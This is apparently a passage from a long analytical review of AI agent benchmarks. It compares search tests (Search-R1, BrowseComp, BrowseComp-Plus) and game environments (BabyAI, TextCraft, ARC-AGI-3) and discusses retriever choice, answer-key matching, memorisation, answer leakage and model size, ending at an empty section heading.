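Researchers use "deep search" for two very different kinds of test. In one, a model answers encyclopedia-style questions by searching a fixed set of documents. AgentGym-RL's search test is of this kind, and its seven question collections come from *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). For the question "Who got the first Nobel Prize in Physics?", a model in the Search-R1 set-up might write the query "first Nobel Prize in Physics winner". A program called a retriever compares the query with passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and returns the three closest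 matches. The model then searches again or answers "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", though one search is usually enough.

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a test of the other kind. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are easy to check but hard to find. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the question writers confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research couldn't solve them. One question asks for a fictional character who occasionally breaks the fourth wall, got help from selfless ascetics in his backstory, is known for his humour, and had a TV show with fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and 1980s. None of these clues makes a good search query. An agent could list short-lived shows from those decades, pick out the comic characters who talk to the audience, and check each one's backstory for monks or hermits.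 The answer is Plastic Man, a comic-book hero, and an agent that has the name can confirm the clues in a few searches.

Training on encyclopedia-style questions, such as those in HotpotQA, seems to help only a little with questions like those in BrowseComp. In *DeepDive*, Lu, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 7.5% on a sample of 266 BrowseComp questions before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on HotpotQA raised this to 9.2%, and training on harder questions raised it to 12.0%. These two results differ by only about one standard error, but a test of Search-R1 on BrowseComp questions supports the same conclusion.

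### How much the search engine matters

That test comes from *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025). They replaced the live web with a fixed set of documents so that they could change the retriever and the model separately. They gave o3 each BrowseComp question with its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. Students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages. Chen and colleagues dropped questions with missing or inadequate evidence, which left 830. They then added distracting pages from Google searches on parts of each question, bringing the total to 100,195 documents.

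The three studies differ in nearly everything around the model:

| | Search-R1 | DeepDive on BrowseComp | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Wikipedia, 2018 | live web | 100,195 saved pages |
| Results per query | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| What the agent reads | short passages | summaries, and any page it opens | the first 512 tokens of each page |
| Scorer | exact match | Llama-3.1-70B as judge | GPT-4.1 as judge |

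Chen and colleagues tested models with two main retrievers. BM25, a classic method, ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a neural network that turns queries and documents into lists of numbers and finds the closest match, so it can retrieve a relevant page that uses different words from the query. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

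| Model | With BM25 | With Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 14.2 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 20.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5 | 33.0 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 20.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3 | 36.8 | 22.4 |

GPT-5 leads o3 by 6.6 points with either retriever, but o3 with the better retriever scores 7.6 points higher than GPT-5 with BM25. If one paper had tested o3 with the better retriever and another had tested GPT-5 with BM25, a reader comparing their results would have wrongly concluded that o3 was the better model.

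The order of the other four models also changes, with Claude Sonnet 4 last of the four with BM25 and first with the better retriever. But only ten questions out of 830 separate the best of the four from the worst with BM25, so chance could have produced that order. The two leaders, GPT-5 and o3, are far ahead of these models with both retrievers. Part of that gap may come from searching more, since GPT-5 and o3 make more than 20 searches per question and the others make about 10.

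With BM25, the 32-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 answered 32 questions correctly (3.86%), while GPT-5 answered 464. Chen and colleagues gave Search-R1 the prompt it was trained with, so unfamiliar instructions can't explain the result. But it was trained on much easier questions and on Wikipedia passages.

The amount of each page the agent sees also limits its score. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer appears only after the first 512 tokens of the pages that contain it. An agent that sees only those tokens can still answer correctly by inference or from memory, but it can't read the answer on those pages.

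A collection built around the questions is also easier to search than the web. *CORE* (2026) reduces this problem in two tests. One involves searching about 6.1 million Wikipedia articles to answer 232 BrowseComp questions. The other involves answering BrowseComp-Plus questions by searching 553 million documents from a web collection that other researchers assembled independently of the benchmark.

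### How exact matching rewards practice

Jin and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the answer key. If the key has "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the answer "Wilhelm Röntgen, a German physicist" scores 0. The training reward uses the same rule, so the model learns how the keys are written as well as how to search. A proprietary model has to guess how the keys are written from the prompt.

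Their controls give some idea of how much this matters. All scores below are percentages for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Jin and colleagues trained on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

| Version | Search | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Bamboogle | Mean of seven collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answers at once | no | 13.4 | 40.8 | 12.0 | 18.1 |
| Untrained, reasons first | no | 4.8 | 18.5 | 23.2 | 10.6 |
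| Reinforcement learning | no | 27.0 | 53.7 | 29.3 | 27.1 |
| Untrained, receives passages | yes | 34.9 | 58.5 | 20.8 | 30.4 |
| Search-R1 | yes | 39.3 | 61.0 | 36.8 | 38.5 |

The untrained model scored almost two thirds lower on Natural Questions when it reasoned before answering, although its knowledge was the same. It probably gave longer answers that didn't match the answer key. Reinforcement learning without a search engine doubled the original score, from 13.4% to 27.0%. This training can't have taught the model to find information, yet it produced more than half of the gain that Search-R1 made with search. Better recall may explain some of that, but a simpler explanation is that the model learned the expected answer format.

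Supervised fine-tuning on the same questions had a similar effect. It raised the score on Natural Questions to 31.8% but lowered the score on TriviaQA, which was not in the training data, from 40.8% to 35.4%.

The search training also clearly raised scores. Search-R1 scores 8.1 points higher on average than the untrained model that receives passages. Its best version, which started from weights without instruction tuning, scores 43.1%, or 12.7 points higher than that untrained model. Jin and colleagues report this gain as a relative improvement of 41%.

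Jin and colleagues' main comparison includes only versions of Qwen models. In AgentGym-RL's test, a 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model scored 25.0%, about half of o3's 49.5%, but it may have been at a disadvantage. Its mean over the seven collections was 27.7%, while Jin and colleagues report 39.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the same algorithm. The two tests used different releases of the model and different samples of questions, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain a 12-point gap. AgentGym-RL's own agent has a mean of 41.7%, which is 14 points above Search-R1's mean in the AgentGym-RL test but only 2 points above the mean that Jin and colleagues report.

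### Why o3 loses on Natural Questions

AgentGym-RL's trained agent correctly answered 26 of 50 questions from Natural Questions, compared with 14 for o3. On Bamboogle, which has harder questions, it correctly answered 12 of 50, compared with 37 for o3. Xi and colleagues followed Search-R1's set-up in choosing these collections. If they also used its scorer and training questions, there are several possible explanations for why the agent led on one collection and trailed on the other, all of them partly conjecture.

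The Natural Questions result is unlikely to be due to chance. The second 7-billion-parameter agent that Xi and colleagues trained scored 44%, and none of the 17 untrained models scored above 32%. The difference itself has a *z* of 2.5, which is not strong evidence on its own because the comparison was picked out for looking strange.

Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 60% on TriviaQA but only 8% on Natural Questions, the same as the untrained Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The most plausible cause of the low score is the form of Gemini's answers, because it is hard to believe that it knew or could find so little. TriviaQA's key accepts many alternative names for each answer, more than the Natural Questions key does, so a model can do well on TriviaQA without knowing the expected wording.

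Practice on Natural Questions may also have helped, but it can't explain all of the improvement. The agent's largest gain over its base model, from 6% to 44%, was on 2Wiki, a collection that Search-R1's training questions don't include. The 6% is suspiciously low, because the same Qwen model scored 25.0% on 2Wiki without any search in the tests by Jin and colleagues. The base model in AgentGym-RL therefore probably failed to give a usable answer to many questions, and some of the 38-point gain came from learning to give one.

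Outdated answer keys are another possibility. Many questions in Natural Questions are about things that change, so a model with recent knowledge may give an answer that is correct today but wrong according to an old key. An agent that has learned to rely on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia would avoid this problem. Neither paper tests this.

On Bamboogle, o3 probably benefits from its reasoning. In the Search-R1 controls, reasoning before answering nearly doubled the untrained model's score on Bamboogle but lowered it on Natural Questions, and o3 shows the same pattern. Search-R1's 36.8% on Bamboogle suggests that small models can learn to do better than AgentGym-RL's agent. o3 may also have known many of the answers. To separate these causes, Xi and colleagues could rescore the saved answers with a judge that accepts paraphrases and run o3 again without the search tool.

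### Bare models, borrowed tools and research products

DeepDive illustrates how much a comparison depends on the kind of proprietary system it includes. Lu and colleagues made its training questions by following chains of five to nine links between entities in knowledge graphs, then having Gemini-2.5-Pro blur the details, for instance by turning a date into a range. They discarded any question that GPT-4o with basic search solved at least once in four attempts.

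Their model, based on the open-weight QwQ-32B, first imitated 858 successful attempts by Claude 4 Sonnet. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward was

r′ = r − 0.1 × S,

where r is 1 for a correct answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. S measures how much the agent repeats itself. For each pair of queries, it takes the number of words they share and divides by the number of different words in the two together, and then averages over all pairs. The penalty cut the number of tool calls by about 14%.

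These are some of the BrowseComp scores in their paper:

| System | Browsing tools | Score | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | none | 9.9% | earlier study |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking | none | 2.6% | own run |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking | supplied by Lu and colleagues | 14.7% | own run |
| OpenAI Deep Research | its own | 51.5% | earlier study |
| QwQ-32B, the base model | none | 1.7% | own run |
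| QwQ-32B, the base model | supplied by Lu and colleagues | 1.3% | own run |
| DeepDive-32B after imitation | supplied by Lu and colleagues | 9.5% | own run |
| DeepDive-32B | supplied by Lu and colleagues | 15.3% | own run |

Lu and colleagues write that their agent surpasses several strong proprietary baselines. One of these is o1 without browsing, which could answer only from memory, so beating it on a browsing test is weak evidence of which model would search better.

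The comparison with Claude 4 Sonnet is fairer because both models used browsing tools from the same researchers. Their scores differ by 0.6 points, less than half a standard error, so DeepDive-32B matched the model it had learned from. That is a good result for an open model of its size, though unlike Claude, it had been trained with those tools.

OpenAI Deep Research is a finished product with its own search tools, and it leads DeepDive-32B by 36 points. Part of the lead could come from the product making several attempts at each question and choosing between them without its users knowing. On the 266-question sample, DeepDive-32B scored 12.0% with one attempt. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 18.8%, and taking the answer that needed the fewest tool calls raised it to 24.8%.

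Training on questions that resemble the test's also helped. Lu and colleagues had annotators write new questions with o3, modelled on BrowseComp. Training on these instead of the knowledge-graph questions raised the BrowseComp score to 22.2% according to their table, or 20.8% according to their text. On SEAL-0, which tests whether an agent can choose among different search results, the score fell slightly, from 25.5% to 23.0%.

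Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. *BrowseMaster* (2025) tested its agent on 200 randomly chosen BrowseComp questions, used a different judging model from DeepDive's, and took some competitors' scores from the competitors' own papers. With 200 questions, a score of 30% has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, not counting any difference between judges.

### Answering from memory

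The closed-book control tests a model on the same questions without any search tools. Without this control, a high score may come from facts the model learned in training rather than from searching. This is especially a problem when one model is much larger than the other, since larger models tend to retain more facts. Even a small model retains many, and Qwen2.5-7B scores 40.8% on TriviaQA without searching.

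BrowseComp was meant to be too obscure for this, but newer models know many of the answers. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six recent models without tools and counted a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. On BrowseComp, the open-weight models MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did almost equally well overall, for very different reasons:

| Model | Solved without tools | Added by search | Solved with tools |
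|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 28.5 points | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.4% | 49.4 points | 69.8% |

These results, from May 2026, also show how quickly open-weight models have improved. The earlier DeepDive-32B solved 37.6% of the questions in its 266-question sample at least once in eight attempts, while the newer models had four attempts.

Subtracting the closed-book score only partly corrects for memory, because a model that can't answer a question from memory may still remember enough to guess a candidate and look it up. A model that thought of Plastic Man straight away could skip the hard part of that question. *LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from anything it had retrieved. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models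 used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

In another experiment, *LiveBrowseComp* removed every supporting document from the BrowseComp-Plus collection and left only irrelevant and misleading ones. The average score fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when the same models had no search tool. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that the models mainly use search to confirm their guesses. But the models may also have been behaving sensibly, because an agent that finds no support for a remembered answer has some reason to drop it. The result also shows that agents rarely complete search tasks from memory alone, since the models needed the supporting pages for most of their successes.

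The benchmark that gives the paper its name is meant to prevent models from answering from memory. Its 335 questions depend on obscure facts published in the 90 days before it was built, such as details of minor sports matches or earthquakes. Without tools, every model scores below 2%. With tools, scores are 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and the BrowseComp ranking doesn't predict which model does best. Human searchers need about as much effort for either test, so harder questions probably don't explain the drop. The questions will become answerable from memory as newer models train on text from the same period.

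This kind of test would be especially useful for comparing small trained agents with frontier models. A small agent that had learned to search should lose less of its score than a large model that had relied on memory. DeepDive-32B might do relatively well, because its base model answered only 1.7% of BrowseComp questions without tools.

### Answers that turn up during the test

An agent on the live web can also find the test questions, or even their answers. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of this problem. In the mildest, a web address in the search results contains the benchmark's name or a question's number, which can draw the agent away from useful sources. In a more serious case, the agent finds material about the question that narrows the search without giving the answer. In the worst case, a page contains both the question and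 its answer, so the agent only has to copy it. The Plastic Man question is at risk of this because researchers print it as an example in their papers.

Checking the training data doesn't detect such leaks. Lu and colleagues looked for ten-token sequences that their training questions shared with BrowseComp and classed more than 97% of the test questions as clean. This is good evidence that the agent didn't train on the test questions word for word. But the check doesn't cover what the agent found while browsing, and it would miss a training question that asked for the same fact in different words.

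Leaked answers can distort a comparison even if every agent has access to the same web. An agent that makes 100 searches is more likely to find a leaked answer than one that makes 10, and answers have had more time to appear online when an agent is tested in 2026 rather than 2025. Researchers can block known benchmark pages and search saved trajectories for pages that contain the question's wording. A fixed collection like the one in BrowseComp-Plus prevents new leaks, but any leaked page already in the collection stays there until someone removes it.

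## What do scores in games and simulated worlds measure?

A game program tracks the game's exact state, so it can check whether an agent won without an answer key or a judging model. This avoids many of the scoring problems of web and search tests. Small trained agents look strongest in games. AgentGym-RL's best agent beats o3 in BabyAI and SciWorld and solves only two fewer tasks than o3 in TextCraft. But these worlds are small and their rules never change, so an agent may do well in them without being good at planning in general.

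### The rules of the small worlds

In TextCraft, the prompt gives the agent a list of recipes and an item to make, such as flint and steel. The agent writes "get" to pick up an ingredient, "inventory" to see what it has, or "craft" followed by a recipe from the list. A task's depth is the number of levels of crafting it needs.

ScienceWorld (SciWorld) accepts commands such as "pick up", "open" and "focus on". In one task, the agent has to focus on a living thing and then put it in a purple box in the bedroom. The untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model starts in a greenhouse with several plants. It tries to open a beehive with a command the simulator rejects, then focuses on the flower pot that holds a peach tree. This ends the attempt on turn 2 with a score of 0, apparently because a pot isn't alive. The trained agent focuses on a banana tree and completes the task. The untrained model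 had correctly identified the peach tree as a living thing, so it failed because it didn't know how the simulator treats a pot with a tree in it.

FrozenLake and Sokoban are grid puzzles. In FrozenLake, the agent has to reach a goal square without stepping into a hole. In Sokoban, it has to push boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so a single wrong push, such as one into a corner, can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

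BabyAI is a set of rooms joined by coloured doors. On each turn, the agent reads what is in view and how many steps away each thing is. It can turn left or right, move forward, pick up an object, go to an object or go through an open door. The "toggle and go through" action opens a closed door and then takes the agent through it. A locked door needs a key of the same colour.

Xi and colleagues print a trained agent's attempt at the task "go to the blue box". The agent starts in a room with two closed doors, one yellow and one green. It goes through the yellow door, then through a second green door and a grey one, and walks up to a red door on turn 6. It then turns back and reaches the first room on turn 12. On turn 13 it opens the green door it had ignored and sees the blue box four steps ahead. It goes to the box on turn 14 and scores 1. The untrained model also starts with the yellow door,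 but it goes through the red door, finds an empty room, and wanders through rooms it has already seen until it runs out of turns.

Xi and colleagues describe the trained agent's behaviour as strategic backtracking. The agent was also partly lucky, because it turned back from a red door without opening it, and nothing it had seen ruled out a box behind that door. A fixed rule, such as trying every unopened door and backing out of dead ends, would probably have found the box within the 20-turn limit too. The action format also helps the agent. "Go to" walks it to an object in one turn, and 55 of the 90 test tasks seem to require only going to something.

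### Why training helps most here

One way to compare gains across environments is by the share of the untrained model's failures that disappeared after training. For AgentGym-RL's best agent, that share is 90% in BabyAI, 84% in TextCraft and 56% in SciWorld, but only 24% in search and 18% in WebArena.

Training works well in games partly because the rules are clear. The same command in the same situation always has the same effect, so a useful action stays useful. The rewards are also exact. WebArena's scorer can give 0 to a correct answer because of its wording, and training then discourages the actions that led to it. Such mistakes are much less likely in a crafting game.

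Games and simulated worlds also make it easy to give agents a lot of practice. Wang and Ammanabrolu generate text adventures automatically by setting the number of rooms, objects and steps, so they can always make new tasks. In *GlyphBench*, a collection of more than 360 game tasks, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained one model on about 102,000 attempts (100 updates of 1,024 attempts each). In contrast, Xi and colleagues had 372 training tasks for WebArena and had to build a way to restore the web servers after every attempt.

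Because each attempt at a game takes little computation, researchers can also tune the training itself. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tried 60 combinations of settings and difficulty in the game Snake, with 6,144 attempts for each. On the easy version, raising the learning rate (the size of each update) from one millionth to five millionths increased the final score from 0.587 to 0.900. Doubling that higher rate brought the score close to zero. A team that trains on websites can rarely run such a search, so its agents may fall further short of what training could achieve.

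### Near the ceiling

Six of the untrained models in the AgentGym-RL study score 93% or 94% in TextCraft. They include o3, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from 2024. Matching o3 in TextCraft therefore shows no more than matching Llama does, and Llama scores 27.5 points below o3 in the search test.

The highest achievable score may be about 94%. All six models solved every task at depths 1 and 2 and exactly 21 of the 25 tasks at depth 3. If each model had an independent 84% chance of solving each depth-3 task, all six would solve exactly 21 about once in 10,000 tests. More likely, all six failed the same four tasks, perhaps because 20 turns were too few or the recipes were faulty. In that case, even a far more capable model could have beaten the trained agent's 91% by only about three tasks.

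Depth 4 might separate the strongest models, but it seems to have only three tasks. A model that could solve half of all such tasks would still fail all three one time in eight. Distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 40% success rate with the usual 80% power would take about 30 tasks per model.

On BabyAI, the 7-billion-parameter model was 14 points ahead of the 3-billion-parameter one before training. After training with a fixed turn limit, the smaller model scored 93.3% and the larger one 92.2%. The two models may now be equally good, or the test may be too easy to show which is better.

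SciWorld scores are further from the maximum, apart from some odd results for untrained models. Most of the trained agent's lead over o3 there comes from the conductivity tasks. Because the rules are fixed, an agent that has met the same substances many times in training could learn which box each one belongs in without learning to build a circuit. Testing the agent on invented substances, whose properties it could discover only by experiment, would show whether it had learned to do the experiment.

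### From one game to another

A game can still be good evidence of planning if skill learned in it carries over to other games. The easiest kind of transfer is to a larger version of the same game. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on text adventures of one size and tested it on other sizes. The table gives success rates in per cent for tasks that take four steps to solve, or eight in the last column.

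| Trained on | 2 rooms, 12 objects | 8 rooms, 3 objects | 8 rooms, 12 objects | 4 rooms, 6 objects, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 8 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 rooms, 3 objects | 40 | 51 | 27 | 12 |
| 8 rooms, 3 objects | 50 | 68 | 51 | 21 |
| The version in the test | 54 | 68 | 51 | 59 |

Agents trained in eight rooms with three objects did as well in eight rooms with twelve objects as agents trained on that version. But the best model trained on four-step tasks solved 21% of eight-step tasks, compared with 59% for a model trained on eight-step tasks directly. The agents had learned to explore and handle objects, but they still needed practice on longer tasks to plan further ahead.

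A model's skill at a game can also depend on how the prompt presents the board. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play Tic-Tac-Toe, using positions whose best moves they had computed exactly. Their best model was 73% accurate when the prompt described the board in words and 44% accurate when the prompt showed it in keyboard characters. The trained models also chose corresponding moves on rotated or mirrored versions of a board only a little more than half the time. Nagar and Tan examined the models' internal activity and found that training mainly strengthened information already present in the prompt, such as how far the game had progressed, while threats and symmetries remained weakly represented.

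Nagar and Tan conclude that the models had adapted to the task rather than learned to reason about the game. Simple memorisation doesn't explain the results, because the models learned about as well when the test boards, with all their rotations and reflections, were absent from training. They also argue that the gains go beyond learning the answer format. When they forced untrained models to use the right template, those models found the best move 0.4–8.0% of the time, against 27–76% for the trained ones. But random legal moves are correct about 39% of the time even in positions with five or more options, so the untrained models were probably choosing many illegal moves. This may be because of the unusual numbering, in which X's moves run from 1 to 9 and O's from 10 to 18. Learning that numbering could account for a good part of the gain.

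The best evidence on the other side comes from training on many games at once. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 GlyphBench games and tested it on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated problems in areas such as arithmetic, logic and simple games. The model scored 63.48%, higher than the base model and versions trained on mathematics or code. The comparison with the mathematics and code versions is useful because almost any further training might help a model finish its answers properly. However, Reasoning Gym includes puzzles and games, so it may favour a model trained on games. Creus Castanyer and colleagues claim better transfer only on this benchmark.

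In work on lmgame-Bench, a set of video games and puzzles for language models, training on Sokoban or Tetris reportedly improved performance on other games, planning problems and WebShop. By contrast, in the follow-up to AgentGym-RL, training in one environment added only 3.4 points on average in the others.

Some researchers see games as a way to teach general planning, while others see a high score as evidence of skill in one game. Both can be right, because a model trained on 100 games has to learn something that works in most of them, unlike a model trained on one. AgentGym-RL's agents probably trained in one world each, so their scores in BabyAI and TextCraft are good evidence of skill in those two worlds but weak evidence of planning ability elsewhere.

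### Games with unfamiliar rules

ARC-AGI-3 (Chollet, 2026) tests whether an agent can work out a game it has never seen. On each turn, the agent receives a 64 × 64 grid of numbers that stand for 16 colours, along with a list of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). It is not told what the objects are, what the actions do or how to win. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the number people needed on their first try. An agent that wins but takes many more actions than people did therefore gets a low score, whereas in BabyAI any win within 20 turns counts as 1.

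People can solve all of the games in ARC-AGI-3, but frontier models scored below 1% in March 2026. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reviews 160 attempts by two of these models. In one common failure, the model recognised the immediate effect of an action but misunderstood the game as a whole. An agent trained in BabyAI for hundreds of updates doesn't have this difficulty there, because it has already learned what a door is and what "toggle" does.

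Scores then rose quickly, and by July GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78% on ARC Prize's unpublished semi-private games. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI attributed much of its model's difficulty to memory. The official harness discarded earlier reasoning, except for notes the model had saved. When the harness instead kept the reasoning and compressed long histories, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first.

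ARC Prize now reports scores under both conditions. The GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The other figures are from December 2026 and come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness (own notes only) | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
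| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

The best models reached the benchmark's ceiling nine months after it appeared, when their reasoning was kept. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

There is little evidence of how small models trained by reinforcement learning would do on these games. In June, the leader of ARC Prize's competition for open-source entries was a team called Tufa Labs, which used the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B. The model played by writing and running Python code. According to ARC Prize, the team attributed its gains to better base models and the ability to read images, and found that hand-made tools made the model worse. ARC Prize doesn't mention reinforcement learning in its account. Tufa Labs later won the final competition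 with 72.56%. The winning entries run offline, so this one can't have called a proprietary model. Its score is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's in the standard harness, but Tufa Labs used its own harness and may have faced different games. The result suggests that open models can do well on unfamiliar games, but it doesn't show whether training like AgentGym-RL's would help.

Testing a trained agent on an established collection of games can show how it handles unfamiliar games only if researchers check for overlap with its training environments. BALROG, a set of games for testing language models, includes BabyAI, which AgentGym-RL's agent trained in.

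### Maps, memory and hints

The help a harness gives a player affects what a win shows. Keeping a model's reasoning in ARC-AGI-3 adds no information about the game, so a model that wins this way has still worked out the rules for itself. Zeng and colleagues go further and supply a method, in which the model writes the rules of each game as a program, tests the program against what happens and uses it to plan. With two Claude models, this method scored about 99% on the public games, although Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80 with the second model and kept the higher score.

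Aids that contain information about a game can raise a model's score, as in Craftax, a survival game with nine floors. Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same game in three forms. The model reached 11.4% of the maximum reward when the harness drew the surroundings as a map of text symbols, 3.7% when it was shown the screen as an image, and 0.3% with the game's original text description. Each form had only five attempts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the task is clearly easier for a model that is given the map than for one that has to build it from a description.

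The researchers also compared two harnesses. The basic one showed the instructions and the history of the game, while Guided Memory kept a short record of plans, landmarks and recent actions, and gave advice for the current floor. With the basic harness, GPT-5.6 Sol levelled off at about 11% however much it reasoned. With Guided Memory and maximum reasoning effort, it reached 15.8%. GPT-6 Astra reached 51.4% in a single attempt with Guided Memory. Luna, the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models, did better on average with the basic harness, so extra support doesn't help every model.

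Guided Memory combines a record of the agent's own experience with outside advice, and the comparison can't separate their effects. The higher score could come from the record helping the model use what it had found out, or it could mainly show that the model can follow a strategy someone else had worked out. Running the game with each aid on its own would show which one produces the gain.

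## What do the results say about model size and the gap between open and proprietary models?

Small trained agents have outscored much larger models on web, search and game tests. Xi and colleagues conclude from their own results that further training and more computation at test time have "higher scaling potential than model size". They support this with a plot of overall score (the mean over five environments) against number of parameters, in which their trained 7-billion-parameter agent scores far above models nearly ten times as large. If this holds widely, a team with a modest budget could train a small open-weight model instead of paying for a larger one.

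### The missing model

The plot contains only open-weight models. Xi and colleagues call o3 and Gemini-2.5-Pro larger, but can't plot them because OpenAI and Google haven't disclosed their sizes. The open models also differ in family and release date. Llama-3.1-70B averages 48.5% and Qwen2.5-72B averages 42.8%, although they are almost the same size. The newer Qwen3-32B scores 43.8% with fewer than half the parameters of either.

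The cleanest comparison uses models from one family and generation:

| Model | Untrained | Trained in the test environments |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 42.8% | not tested |

On these tasks, training the small model added 34 points, while replacing it with an untrained model with ten times the parameters would have added 15. The plot can't show whether size still matters after training, because it compares the trained small model only with untrained large ones.

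The 72-billion-parameter model can't gain 34 points in every environment, because it already scores 88.9% in BabyAI and 77% in TextCraft. As a rough guess, if training removed the same share of its failures in each environment as it did for the 7-billion-parameter model, its average would be about 66%, ahead of both the trained smaller model and o3.

The plot also has no axis for training effort, so it can't show which investment returns more per dollar. Every model on it had the same turn limits, so the claim about test-time computation is based on other experiments.

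*ClawGUI* (2026) also concludes that training contributes more than model scale alone, again without training a large model in the same way. It reports that a trained 2-billion-parameter agent completes 17.1% of a set of phone tasks, against 11.9% for Qwen3-VL-32B and 16.4% for UI-Venus-72B. A system that combines Gemini-3-Pro with a 7-billion-parameter model for locating items on the screen scores 55.6% on those tasks.

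### Studies that fill all four cells

A few studies apply one training method to models of different sizes. The table gives success rates in per cent before and after reinforcement learning. The figures for *MAI-UI*, a family of agents that operate apps through their graphical interface, come from the *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025). Its "before" scores are for models that had already learned by imitation.

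| Test | Smaller model | Before | After | Larger model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text adventures, 4 steps | 1.5B | 15 | 80 | 7B | 65 | 98 |
| Text adventures, 8 steps | 1.5B | 1 | 59 | 7B | 28 | 72 |
| AgentGym-RL, five environments | 3B | 18.1 | 46.9 | 7B | 27.7 | 57.5 |
| AgentRL, five kinds of task | 14B | 27.2 | 67.7 | 32B | 37.2 | 70.4 |
| MAI-UI | 8B | 64.7 | 70.7 | 32B | 69.8 | 73.3 |

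In every row, the trained small model beats the untrained large one, as Xi and colleagues would expect, but the trained large model beats both. A plot without the last column would make model size look much less useful than it is.

The benefit of size does shrink after training in four of the five rows. In the eight-step text adventures of Wang and Ammanabrolu, for example, the gap between the two models falls from 27 points to 13. Part of this is a ceiling effect, most clearly in the four-step adventures, where the larger model reaches 98%. The exception is AgentGym-RL, where training adds 28.8 points to the 3-billion-parameter model and 29.8 to the 7-billion-parameter one. (Both are the versions with a fixed turn limit.)

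That average combines very different results across environments. In BabyAI, the two trained models finished within one task of each other. In SciWorld, the smaller one scored 22.5% and the larger one 50.5%, although they started at 1.0% and 1.5%. Much of that gap comes from tasks that involve finding something, where the larger model solved 29 of 44 after training and the smaller one solved none. With one training run per size, we can't tell whether the smaller model was incapable of learning these tasks or had an unlucky run.

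AgentRL covers a wider range of model sizes. Zhang and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models on the same five kinds of task. The last column gives the highest score on each kind of task among the eight proprietary models in their comparison.

| Task | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B | Best proprietary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 92.4 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 94.5 | 73.6 |
| Database | 60.0 | 63.7 | 72.2 | 70.4 | 70.1 |
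| Knowledge graph | 55.0 | 57.8 | 72.8 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Operating system | 40.5 | 40.8 | 43.6 | 51.7 | 53.1 |
| WebShop | 52.1 | 56.1 | 58.5 | 58.6 | 40.1 |
| Mean | 60.0 | 62.0 | 67.7 | 70.4 | 60.3 |

Model size makes almost no difference in ALFWorld, the simulated household, but larger models score 22 points higher on the knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. ALFWorld has a small set of routines that a 3-billion-parameter model can learn. Knowledge graph questions vary more, and each requires a new sequence of queries, which may be why larger models do better on them. Testing only on ALFWorld would therefore make size seem irrelevant.

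A large model with some agent training doesn't necessarily outperform a small one. AgentLM-70B, from an earlier project, averages 51.4% on these tasks, well below AgentRL's 3-billion-parameter model. The two differ in base model and training method, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size either.

Larger models may also transfer more of what they learn to unfamiliar tasks. After training in CodeGym's synthetic environments, a 32-billion-parameter model gained 7.3 points on outside benchmarks, compared with 2.8 for a 7-billion-parameter model.

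### Size and the method of training

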